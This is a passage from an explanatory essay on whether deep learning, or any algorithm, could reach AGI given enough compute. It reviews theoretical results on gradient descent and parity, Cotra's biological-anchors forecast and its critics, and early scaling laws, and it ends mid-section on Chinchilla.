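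We can't tell from either property whether training will find the right weights. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) explains why it can't always do so. If training always found the best weights, it could learn every function that a computer can calculate efficiently, including ciphers, whose security depends on nobody being able to work out the rule from examples. This is impossible if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Finding the weights that best fit the data is NP-hard even for a network with two hidden units. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and hardly anyone expects a fast method that always works.

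These results apply to every learner, including the brain, so they don't put deep learning at a disadvantage. They also concern the worst case. In practice, a deep network often has more weights than training examples, and many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly. Most of those settings would do terribly on new data, but gradient descent tends to find ones that do well, for reasons theorists partly understand.

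### A network with another algorithm inside it

A theorem by Abbe and Sandon comes closest to taking us from "some algorithm" to deep learning. They first stated it in *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) and developed it in their 2020 paper. Suppose some algorithm can learn a family of yes-or-no rules from labelled examples, and the numbers of examples and steps it needs are polynomial in n, the number of bits in each example, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n². Then a neural network of polynomial size can learn the same family, to practically the same accuracy, by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD, the usual form of gradient descent, corrects the weights after each example or small batch instead of after the whole dataset.

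This sounds as if it settles the matter, but the proof works by building the other algorithm into the network. Any algorithm that learns from examples takes in an example, combines it with what is in memory, and changes the memory. Abbe and Sandon get a network to do this as follows:

1. They write the algorithm's calculations as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, and turn each gate into a unit. They choose the weights so that a small change to any of them makes no difference to the unit's output. Gradient descent then calculates a correction of zero and leaves the circuit alone.
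2. They store each bit of memory in the sign of a weight. The circuit controls whether corrections can reach that weight. If they can, and the network's answer is wrong, one training step multiplies the weight by −1, which flips the bit.
3. A right answer produces no correction, so the network would store only the examples it got wrong, which could be an unrepresentative sample. To avoid this, the network picks a label at random and outputs the opposite. Whenever the random label is right, the output is wrong, and the correction writes the example into memory. About half the examples go to waste.
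4. Once the memory holds enough, the circuit calculates answers from it and the network outputs those.

Here, gradient descent only writes to memory. The learning happens in the circuit, which was in the starting weights before training began. To reach AGI this way, you would first need a learning algorithm that reaches AGI, and then copy it into a network by hand.

In theory, you don't need to know the algorithm. Abbe and Sandon note that the circuit could hold a general procedure that learns whatever any algorithm could learn within a chosen polynomial limit. The standard way to build such a procedure is to try every short program and keep the one that predicts best. But the number of programs doubles with each extra bit of length, so finding a 1,000-bit program, about 125 characters of code, could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tries, or roughly 10³⁰¹. Because the program's length doesn't depend on n, this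 number is a constant in the theory, and the procedure still counts as polynomial.

The theorem has other impractical constants. One version of the proof tolerates a little noise in the corrections, but it assumes that n is greater than 2⁶⁷ × 3⁶, or about 10²³, so a single training example would take up 13 billion terabytes. The learning rate, which scales each correction, is about 10⁸³, whereas Abbe and Sandon used 0.1 in an ordinary experiment. They call their choices "in many ways unreasonable" and say that it would be much more efficient to run the original algorithm directly. They also sketch a version with a more normal network and a lower learning rate, but it would also have the algorithm built in.

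Because of the theorem, nobody can prove that deep learning in the broadest sense, with any network and any starting weights, fails to learn rules that another efficient algorithm can learn from examples. So anyone who thinks that no amount of compute would be enough for deep learning to reach AGI must be talking about the networks and starting weights that people actually use, or about some part of AGI that the theorem doesn't cover.

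This does not affect the milder position that deep learning would need a finite but impractically large amount of compute. If copying an algorithm into a network squared the compute it needed, a lifetime of human brain computation would go from 10²⁴ FLOP, based on Carlsmith's central figure, to 10⁴⁸ FLOP, about 10²¹ times the estimate for training GPT-6 Astra.

### Parity, an easy rule that averages cannot reveal

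Under more realistic conditions, gradient descent can fail at a problem that a much older algorithm solves easily. The problem is to learn a rule, called a parity, from labelled strings of n bits. A string's label is 1 if it has an odd number of 1s in a fixed, secret set of positions, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose n is 3 and the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. Let s₁ be 1 if the first position is in the secret set and 0 if it isn't, and define s₂ and s₃ in the same way. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, the examples become equations:

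- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

The first and last equations give s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, and the secret positions are the first and third. This method is Gaussian elimination, the ordinary way to solve simultaneous equations. It needs slightly more than n random examples and about n³ steps. For n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ possible rules, but a little over a hundred examples and about a million steps are enough to identify the right one.

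Now suppose a learner gets only averages over all the examples, each with a small error, and never sees an individual example. For instance, it can request an estimate of how often the label is 1 when the first bit is 1, or how often a proposed rule is right. The computer scientist Michael Kearns introduced this kind of learning in the 1990s and called these requests statistical queries.

They are almost useless for parity, because any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings. A proposed rule with 49 of the 50 secret positions scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin, so the learner can't tell that it is getting closer and has to test an exponentially large number of rules.

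Gradient descent on a whole dataset uses the examples in much the same way, because each correction is an average over all of them. Abbe and Sandon proved that if the corrections contain a tiny amount of random noise, no network of polynomial size can learn parity in fewer than 2ⁿᐟ¹⁰ steps once n is large enough, whatever its starting weights. For n = 1,000, this formula gives about 10³⁰ steps.

SGD on single examples can avoid this limit. Abbe and Sandon's network, which has Gaussian elimination built into its starting weights, would learn a parity rule from about 2n examples. But they also tried SGD on an ordinary network with three hidden layers of 128 units and random starting weights. They made 1,000 images of a 13-by-13 grid, coloured each square black with probability one half, and labelled each image by whether its number of black squares was odd. The network learned the labels of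 its training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Gaussian elimination would have needed only slightly more than 169 images to learn the rule.

Abbe and colleagues later worked out how the power of SGD depends on batch size and arithmetic precision. In a batch of b examples, each example contributes only 1/b of the average correction, so rounding more coarsely than that can erase the details of individual examples. Let ρ be the size of the rounding steps. If b × ρ is less than 1/8, SGD on a suitably built network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. If b is well above log(n)/ρ², SGD can do no more than statistical queries. What SGD can do between these two ranges is unknown.

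If the computer rounds to the nearest 1/1,024, for example, SGD keeps its full power with batches of fewer than 128 examples, and loses it with batches of many millions. Keeping that power with a batch of a million takes about 23 bits of precision. Developers often train with fewer bits than that, so some real training runs may lack SGD's full power. They could use smaller batches or more precise arithmetic, but that alone would not let an ordinary network learn parity, because the positive result again depends on specially built networks.

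### Are natural tasks like parity?

With parity, a learner that has found nearly all of the secret set still predicts no better than chance. Abbe and Sandon think pictures and sounds are different. The objects in a photograph are related to whether the scene is outdoors, which is related to whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A network with random weights probably already responds slightly to blue in that corner, and gradient descent can build on this. Even parity becomes learnable if the secret set is small enough. With 3 secret positions out of 100, there are only 161,700 possible rules, compared with about 10²⁹ for 50 positions.

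They expect an ordinary network to struggle with some tasks that are closer to reasoning. One is to tell whether a large graph, a set of points joined by lines, is all in one piece when no small part of it gives a clue, which a simple search program can do easily. Another is to work out which symbol stands for which digit from sums that show only one digit of the answer. These are unproven conjectures about networks that start with random weights.

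People can't do parity tasks by intuition either. Someone who looked at a thousand grids would not develop a feel for which had an odd number of black squares. She would count them, and if only some squares mattered, she might write down equations. An LLM that can write and run programs can do the same. The parity results limit what gradient descent can put directly into a network's weights, but a trained system with tools can still solve the problem, so the results are weak evidence that deep learning can't reach AGI.

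### A claimed proof that learning human-level AI is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim something much stronger. They say they have proved that no method at all, present or future, can produce human-like AI by learning from data in a feasible amount of time. Since this covers every learning method, it would count against hardware sufficiency as much as deep-learning sufficiency.

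They define a problem called AI-by-Learning. A situation is a string of n bits, and for each situation s, some set Bₛ of the possible behaviours B is human-like. The learner can draw error-free pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D. It has to produce a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that chooses a human-like behaviour with a probability of at least

|Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the success rate of random choice, and ε(n) is a small margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than polynomially. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice is right 1% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. The learner also doesn't have to succeed every time.

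The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. You are given labelled strings and promised that either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to decide which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve this problem quickly. You would treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run the method several times, and test the resulting programs on new examples. If the best program beat chance, the labels must follow a pattern. Nobody expects an NP-hard problem to have a fast solution, so they conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning exists, and that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

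Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. A method that learns human behaviour need not work on the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. The proof assumes a method that works for any distribution that a fast program can sample from. It therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which theorists had known since the 1980s.

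If the argument were sound, it would also rule out learning tasks that deep networks already perform. The mathematics is the same if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs that deep networks have been able to classify since 2012. Guerzhoy points out that the same argument would imply that it is infeasible to learn whether an image is lighter or darker than mid-grey.

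Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that some algorithm generates human behaviour. If that algorithm fits within the length limit, a method that ignores the data and prints the algorithm is fast and works for that one distribution. Nobody knows how to write this method, but complexity theory is about which methods exist. AI-by-Learning can therefore be hard only if one method has to handle many distributions.

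A repaired proof would have to show that human behaviour itself contains patterns too hard to learn. Requiring that a fast program can generate the samples isn't enough, because Guerzhoy notes that this still allows strings no person would produce. He also considers the idea that people can carry out any algorithm, including encryption, so their behaviour includes data as hard to predict as a cipher.

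He answers that people often do such calculations with pen and paper, and their written steps might make learning easier. Steps like these would make parity much easier to learn. If each example included a running note of whether the count so far was odd or even, the note would change only at 1s in secret positions, so a handful of examples would reveal most of the rule. Without the steps, prediction may be impossible for uninteresting reasons, as when a message is encrypted with a key the learner never sees.

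Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning can reach AGI, and he allows that someone might repair the proof. But the proof's standard for success is very low, and current systems already seem to meet it. An LLM chooses among tens of thousands of next pieces of text, and its first choice matches the human writer's far more often than a random choice would. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that they allow success in simple situations and expect failure only as situations grow more complex, but their theorem doesn't establish how complex a situation has to be before systems fail.

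### Which assumptions still stand

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many hardness results, turned out to be false in October 2026. It held that solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with n true-or-false variables, takes time that grows exponentially with n. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* that an OpenAI model refuted it with an algorithm that takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) also discusses results from Anthropic.

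The new algorithm is still far too slow for large, hard cases. With a million variables, the exponent falls only from 1,000,000 to about 270,000, ignoring constants. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, remains open. None of the hardness results in the table depends on the refuted hypothesis.

| Result | Unproven assumption | What it limits |
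|---|---|---|
| Finding the best weights is NP-hard, even with two hidden units | P ≠ NP, for this to rule out a fast method | Every method of finding them |
| No fast method learns every efficiently computable function | One-way functions exist, which would imply P ≠ NP | Every learner |
| Learning parity takes exponentially many statistical queries, or steps of noisy gradient descent on full averages | None | Learners that get only noisy averages |
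| No fast method solves AI-by-Learning for every distribution | NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm, even one that makes random choices | Every learner |

The refutation does make van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion harder to quantify. They say that learning to handle situations of human complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of resources. But even if P ≠ NP, NP-hardness implies only that the running time eventually outgrows every polynomial, which doesn't determine the running time for any particular n. Theorists often used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to get more specific estimates, and they can no longer do so.

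Only the parity results separate one learning method from another. The rest apply to every learner, so they can't show that deep learning needs more compute than the brain's algorithm.

### What theory leaves to experiment

No theorem covers the case that matters most for AGI, which is an ordinary network with random starting weights, trained by SGD on the kinds of data people learn from. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that such a network will fail to learn a function that has almost no correlation with what random networks compute. Even if someone proves this, we would still have to find out which human skills involve such functions.

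Training might also produce the sort of weights that Abbe and Sandon set by hand. An LLM can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, so training on text has already produced some kind of learning procedure inside the network. We can't tell from theory how good that procedure can become, or how much training compute that would take.

Researchers can study these questions by training networks of different sizes and measuring how error falls with size, which is how they obtain scaling laws. They can also test the networks on problems unlike those in training. Such experiments can provide evidence about C_deep, the least compute with which deep learning could reach AGI, but they can't measure C_any, the least compute with which any algorithm could do so, because an untried algorithm might need less.

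## How did the biological anchors forecast get from the brain to deep learning?

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much compute deep learning would need to produce transformative AI, long before anyone could afford that much. She started from Carlsmith's figure for the brain's computing power, which is evidence about what some algorithm can do with that much compute. She then combined it with measurements of how much data neural networks need as they grow, which let her make an estimate for deep learning in particular.

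She was forecasting transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that raises the world economy's growth rate from about 3% a year to roughly 30%. TAI differs slightly from AGI, because a system could have that effect without being able to do everything people can. But the two are close, because she expected that a single model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person to have that effect.

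Cotra first asked how much training compute TAI would take with the algorithms of 2020, if researchers had two to five years to design the system. She then estimated when someone could pay for it. As Epoch AI explains in a guide to the report, she treated compute as a key bottleneck, which let her use FLOP as a stand-in for progress towards TAI.

### The formula

Most of Cotra's estimates use one formula:

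training compute = F × H × K × Pᵅ

F is the running compute, in FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of thinking a person does in a second, however fast the computer runs. P is the number of weights in the network, and K × Pᵅ is the number of training examples it needs. Cotra estimated K at about 1,700 and α at about 0.8 from measurements on existing networks, so a network with ten times as many weights needs about six times as many examples. H is the effective horizon, the subjective time the model must spend on an example before there is feedback on whether it did well.

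For F, Cotra took 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied it by ten, on the assumption that networks designed by people would be somewhat less efficient. To get P, she looked at how much calculation existing networks do with each weight, and settled on about 30 FLOP per weight per second. That gives 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, nearly two thousand times as many as GPT-3 has. If the horizon is a year, or 3 × 10⁷ seconds, the sum is:

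- 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ examples
- 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁷ × 6 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP

Cotra's own median for a horizon of about a year is 10³⁸. She drew each quantity from a wide range of values, so her medians can differ from this simple product. The difference is a factor of about 20 for the shortest horizons.

Only F comes from the brain, while P, K and α come from neural networks. The estimate therefore holds only if a deep network of roughly the brain's size can do what the brain does and the trend in data needs continues far beyond the network sizes anyone had tested, neither of which neuroscience can establish.

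### How long is the horizon?

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, so its horizon is very short. If a model has to learn an unfamiliar video game, an hour may pass before anyone can tell how well it learns.

Cotra's argument for a long horizon begins with how much more experience gradient descent needs than people do. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, while a human professional needs a few years. Cotra doubted that researchers could design a learning algorithm by hand that would close this gap. She thought they would more likely use gradient descent to find a network that contains a better learning procedure, an approach called meta-learning. Evolution similarly produced animals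 that learn quickly, through selection that depended on how each animal fared over a lifetime of months or years. If it takes that long to see which of two similar learners is better, the horizon H could be months or years too.

She also gave several reasons why H might be much shorter. People can reward a model for early steps that usually lead to good results, as adults do when they praise a child for finishing her homework. A model might also learn short steps of reasoning and string them together. OpenAI's program for the game Dota beat people in matches of about 20 minutes with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

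If a model needs a mixture of horizons, the average depends heavily on the proportions. In a simple version, a fraction q of the examples have a horizon of about a second, the same fraction of the rest have a horizon about ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8, but 4.4 years if q is 0.2, and training then takes about 150,000 times as much compute. Nobody knew the right value of q, so Cotra split the range into short, medium and long horizons and made a separate estimate for each.

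### The genome, a lifetime and evolution

The genome anchor uses the same formula but replaces P with the number of bytes in the human genome, about 750 million. Evolution selected among compact genomes that grow into large brains, so perhaps researchers could search among equally compact designs. Cotra doubted that they would soon find a way. She thought it more plausible that the genome's size indicates how many long-horizon examples an ordinary network needs. Even on that interpretation, a model that learned new games as quickly as a person should have cost only a few million dollars to train in 2020. Nobody had such a model, which counted against this anchor.

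The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs in about 32 years. Cotra raised it a thousandfold, partly because existing models needed far more data than a person gets, and partly because babies start with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects. She then gave less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford. AlphaStar had taken only about 10²³ FLOP, and she thought some company would already have produced TAI if a somewhat larger run could do it. This adjustment moved the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

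For the evolution anchor, she estimated how much computation all animal nervous systems have done since the first neurons. A typical ancestor was probably something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, that makes 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds.

Cotra thought deep learning would probably need much less computation than evolution did. By her estimates, training AlphaStar used less computation than one second of evolution, so AlphaStar would be comparable to the earliest jellyfish-like animals if the two processes were equally efficient. The estimated training computation for GPT-6 Astra equals about a minute and a half of evolution.

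| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | What has to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | A learner not much less efficient than the brain |
| Neural network, short horizon (up to 17 minutes) | 10³¹ | 20% | Deep learning |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | Deep learning, with a compact design or few long-horizon examples |
| Neural network, medium horizon (up to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | Deep learning |
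| Neural network, long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10³⁸ | 15% | Deep learning, with very slow feedback |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | A search about as efficient as natural selection |
| More than any of these | None given | 10% | Unknown |

Cotra put three quarters of the weight on anchors that apply only if deep learning works. The lifetime and evolution anchors start from processes that produced human intelligence, so they are also evidence that some algorithm can produce such intelligence. Cotra used them more narrowly, to estimate what researchers could achieve with 2020 methods or ones they could soon develop.

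### The lifetime anchor without deep learning

Byrnes reads the lifetime anchor differently in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. He assumes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm fundamentally unlike a deep network, that people could understand it, and that they will eventually work it out. He says he doesn't exactly believe all this, but wants to see what would follow.

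Cotra's argument from what companies had failed to do then counts only against training TAI with little compute by known methods. No company could have trained TAI with an algorithm that nobody had discovered, however little compute it would have needed.

Byrnes also rejects most of the case for raising the estimate a thousandfold. Carlsmith had already translated the brain's activity into FLOP, so Byrnes thinks a further allowance for the inefficiency of human technology counts the same thing twice. He expects the right adjustment to lower the estimate, because programmers don't have to imitate neurons. For instance, one line of code that calculates a sine wave could do the work of thirty neurons that send a wave of activity round a loop.

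On these assumptions, Byrnes finds it plausible (which he defines as more than 25% likely) that training would cost less than $10 million. Training with 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 140 days at the rate DeepMind trained AlphaStar. A newly found algorithm could then immediately use a large stock of existing hardware, known as a compute overhang.

So 10²⁴ FLOP can be a poor estimate of what deep learning needs (C_deep) even if it is more than the best algorithm needs (C_any). Cotra's 5% weight concerns methods within reach of researchers in 2020, and she had largely set aside breakthroughs like those Byrnes describes. Someone could accept that weight and still think the hardware had been sufficient for years.

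### Why an expensive route might set an upper limit

Cotra's best guess was a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares this forecast with the ones from her alternative assumptions. Her best guess gave an 18% chance by 2036 and 80% by 2100, her conservative assumptions gave 2% and 60%, and her aggressive ones gave 45% and 90%.

These dates depend on when one expensive kind of training becomes affordable, but Cotra did not have to predict that anyone would use it. In the last part of the report she argues roughly as follows:

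1. Training a very large network in a known way would produce TAI for C FLOP.
2. By some year Y, a developer will be able to afford C FLOP.
3. By then, someone will probably have produced TAI in that way or a cheaper one.

Suppose a walker knows a path that reaches the next village in ten hours. She should arrive within ten hours, even if she expects to find a shortcut and skip most of the path. But if the path ends at a river with no bridge, she can't use the ten hours to predict when she will arrive. A shortcut may still exist, but she has no reason to think she will find it in time.

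The upper limit therefore holds only if the expensive route works. For the neural-network anchors, this means that deep learning must be sufficient for general intelligence when given a very large amount of compute. If it is, a better algorithm can only bring the date forward. If no amount of compute is enough for deep learning, being able to afford 10³⁸ FLOP sets no limit on how long people will take to find something else.

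Cotra thought there was about an 80% chance that the long-horizon network, or something needing less compute, would be enough with 2020 methods. She pointed out that simple variants of gradient descent had already produced a wide range of useful abilities, including language modelling, and that the main missing ability, quick learning, might only need larger models. She could understand someone putting the figure at a third, but that person would have a much weaker upper limit, even if they agreed with her on every estimate of compute and cost.

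This problem affects the evolution anchor less, because natural selection did produce human beings. But 10⁴¹ FLOP is about a hundred trillion times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, and it covers only the animals' nervous systems. Researchers would also have to simulate a world for the animals to live in, or find a substitute that takes less computation.

Money and compute might not be enough. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky acknowledged that developers also have to set up training so that a model gets a huge number of tries at the right task. This could be prohibitively difficult for scientific research, where an attempt may last years and success is hard to score.

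### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's method in 2021, in an imaginary conversation with earlier forecasters and Open Philanthropy. He thought the comparison with biology was worthless for predicting dates. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He expected them to use computation just as differently.

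He thought the date depended on how much hardware was available, how much people knew about building minds, and how much hardware they would need at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters could plot the growth of hardware, but they knew almost nothing about the other two. Someone who knew nothing about minds might have to repeat all of evolution. As people learned more, the hardware needed would fall towards the amount needed to run one brain, and eventually below it. He said gradient descent had already reduced the amount needed by ten orders of magnitude, and he saw no reason for the decline to stop there.

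Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's compute estimate was too high. He guaranteed that superintelligent systems would not build minds by training enormous networks with gradient descent. He expected human researchers to find a better method too if they had until 2040, and thought they might reach AGI by gradient descent only if AGI came sooner.

He also disputed the upper limit. He suspected that the exact GPT architecture, scaled to Cotra's estimate of human size and trained with the techniques of the day, would level off not far beyond GPT-3. He guessed that it would perform as well as GPT-4, which did not yet exist, but not much better.

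These two criticisms are hard to combine. If the big-network route would work, it gives an upper limit, and Yudkowsky's better methods would make that limit too high. If the route would not work, Cotra's number might be too low. Yudkowsky had the imaginary Open Philanthropy raise this problem and admitted that it had "some justice". He then said that the method told people very little about when AGI would arrive, and that he happened to expect it sooner for other reasons.

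Yudkowsky therefore rejected deep-learning sufficiency, at least for GPT, but was entirely confident of hardware sufficiency. He found it obvious that an AGI could run on less computation than the brain uses, because a chip can do billions of sequential steps per second and a neuron only about two hundred.

### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky answered that Cotra had not assumed anyone would build TAI with 2020 methods. He had already conceded in his essay that she "acts as if" developers would build it by brute-force trial and error, and that they almost certainly wouldn't. He expected narrow systems to become useful first, attract money and data, and gradually broaden as researchers improved them. He used her estimates to judge which dates would be surprising.

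He argued that by 2060 developers would be able to afford training runs about as large as anyone could imagine needing, and would have had 40 years to work on the other obstacles. He gave a 50% chance of TAI by then, and would have found it hard to understand an estimate below 25% or above 75%. He gave at least a 10% chance by 2036 and about a two-thirds chance by 2100.

This answers the complaint that Cotra had ignored new methods well, but it doesn't answer the guess about GPT, because the upper limit holds only if some compute-intensive method works. Karnofsky accepted that this was where he and Yudkowsky disagreed. He did not think the exact GPT architecture would be enough, but he thought something not too far from it would be a strong contender. He called this "tentative and probably true", reversing Yudkowsky's verdict.

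Karnofsky's point about 40 years of further research is a separate argument. If deep learning failed, people might still find another algorithm in that time, but Cotra's compute estimates are little evidence that they would. Karnofsky's 50% covers both the possibility that deep learning works and the possibility that people find another algorithm, so we can't infer from it how confident he was in deep learning itself.

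### Did GPT level off?

Yudkowsky's guess was wrong as a prediction about the successors of GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and later models have been much more than slightly better than it. One of them refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026.

But these models aren't an exact test of what he described. Developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. They also let the model reason at length before it answers. GPT-3 had neither, so the progress since GPT-4 doesn't show that predicting text with a larger GPT-3 would have been enough. No one has trained a network at the scale he was discussing, either. Even Cotra's median for the short horizon, 10³¹ FLOP, is about 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

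Not all the later progress confirms the claim that developers only had to enlarge GPT-3. But reinforcement learning of this kind still adjusts the weights of a deep network by gradient descent, so its success counts in favour of deep learning. Yudkowsky himself classed a comparable improvement, dividing a network into specialised parts, as "very much within the deep learning paradigm". He added that even a change that small could make Cotra's calculation obsolete.

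### A trillion times more compute

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo tried to isolate the disagreement about deep learning in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), where "OOMs" are orders of magnitude. He imagined that in 2016 a "Compute Fairy" made every computer a trillion times faster. Over the next five years, researchers would have the same ideas they had in reality, but DeepMind would use 10³⁵ FLOP instead of the 10²³ it used for AlphaStar, and OpenAI would also use 10³⁵ FLOP for its counterpart to GPT-3. He then asked how likely it was that someone would build TAI.

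The fairy thought experiment sets aside the usual arguments about chip prices and budgets. Someone who answers "almost certain" thinks the ideas of 2020 were good enough and only compute was missing. If she instead thinks an idea was missing and answers "very unlikely", the falling price of computation gives her little reason to expect AGI soon. Kokotajlo thought TAI was likely in the fairy's world, and he called this question his biggest disagreement with Cotra. In her forecast, the anchors with medians below 10³⁵ FLOP have 65% of the weight, but each of them leaves a substantial chance that the true requirement is higher.

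Kokotajlo also argued that if a trillionfold increase in computing power would probably be enough, a thousandfold or millionfold increase might be too, since it would be odd to put all the probability at the very end of the range. A sceptic can reply that he designed his examples of what people could build for the full trillionfold increase, so they provide little evidence about smaller increases. Developers have now covered about four of the twelve orders of magnitude and have also improved their algorithms.

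Another critic complained that the examples sound impressive but don't show what the extra compute would achieve. We can easily calculate how many more training steps 10³⁵ FLOP allows, but we can't infer from that what the resulting system could do. Kokotajlo later conceded that performance might stop improving at some point, as it arguably had for an older kind of recurrent network. The thought experiment makes the disagreement precise, but settling it requires knowing how performance changes with scale.

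A positive answer also doesn't quite mean that deep learning would be enough. With 10³⁵ FLOP, researchers could simulate evolution on a small scale or model brains in detail, and one of those projects might succeed even if deep learning failed.

### The forecast six years later

Scott Alexander reviewed this dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022) and again in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), where he concluded that Cotra had been right about most of the things her critics attacked. Progress since 2020 had come largely from more compute, the scaling laws had mostly held, and no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared. The biggest change came around 2024, when developers began letting models calculate for longer before answering, but Alexander did not think this was large enough to count as a new paradigm.

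Her date nevertheless looked about twenty years too late. When Alexander wrote in February 2026, most forecasts ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He blames the error mainly on her underestimating how fast algorithms would improve, and reports that a later version of the model gives 2030 with updated growth rates. Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before 2050 either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because people would find something better first. Alexander thinks the first happened, though he was describing a trend and did not claim that AGI had arrived.

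One of his arguments about the anchors is mistaken. He says that the short-horizon anchor is "ruled out" because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and, increasingly, tasks that take hours. But Cotra's horizon is the time a model needs on each training example before it gets feedback, which may be quite different from the length of the tasks it can do after training. She suggested that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer tasks. A model that trained mostly on quick feedback and could then work for hours would support the short-horizon anchor. Developers are also still far from that anchor's median of 10³¹ FLOP, although better algorithms make a direct comparison difficult.

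Alexander's review supports deep-learning sufficiency more than it supports hardware sufficiency. Cotra's upper limit needed deep networks to keep improving as developers made them larger, and they did, well past the point where Yudkowsky expected them to stop. This supports hardware sufficiency only because deep learning is one way of using the hardware. Six years of progress with deep networks are almost no evidence about whether a brain-like algorithm could do the same work with 10²⁴ FLOP.

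The evidence for deep learning is still incomplete, because a method that would stall at 10²⁸ FLOP could have produced the same record up to 10²⁷. According to Alexander, the people who still expect AGI much later are mostly those who think the current paradigm will fail. They disagree with him about whether the improvement will continue, and the brain's computing power can't settle that.

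## What do scaling laws show about deep learning?

The best evidence on whether deep networks will keep improving comes from training the same kind of network at many sizes. Researchers have found that its error falls along a smooth curve as they add compute and data. People who think deep learning is enough for AGI expect this curve to continue. They point out that one simple method has kept improving as developers scaled it up, well past the points where critics expected it to stop. They also argue that a network can only keep getting better at predicting human writing by learning what the writing depends on, including facts, logic and people's motives. If so, developers can reach general intelligence with more compute and data and no fundamentally new idea.

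### What a scaling law measures

An LLM gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its error, called the loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if the model was certain and right, and about 2.3 if it gave the right token a one-in-ten chance. Researchers average the loss over text they kept out of training. As Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, this average falls predictably as model size, data and compute grow. It follows a power law, which appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes.

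Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used laws for language models in 2020. Later that year OpenAI fitted this one to the GPT-3 family:

loss = 2.57 × C^−0.048

C is training compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The writer Gwern Branwen used the formula in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) to predict the loss of a much larger successor:

- GPT-3: 2.57 × 3,640^−0.048 ≈ 1.73
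- A model with a thousand times the compute: 2.57 × 3,640,000^−0.048 ≈ 1.24

A thousandfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by 28%, and halving it would take nearly two million times as much compute. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because with enough compute it gives a loss close to zero, and nobody could predict every word of a text with certainty.

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used a form with a floor:

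L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026), which uses the same form, attributes the N term to the model's limited size and the D term to limited data and training. E is the irreducible error, which remains however large the model and dataset become. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues found α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 for language. Their other values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7.

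DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Its successor Chinchilla had only 70 billion weights but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens:

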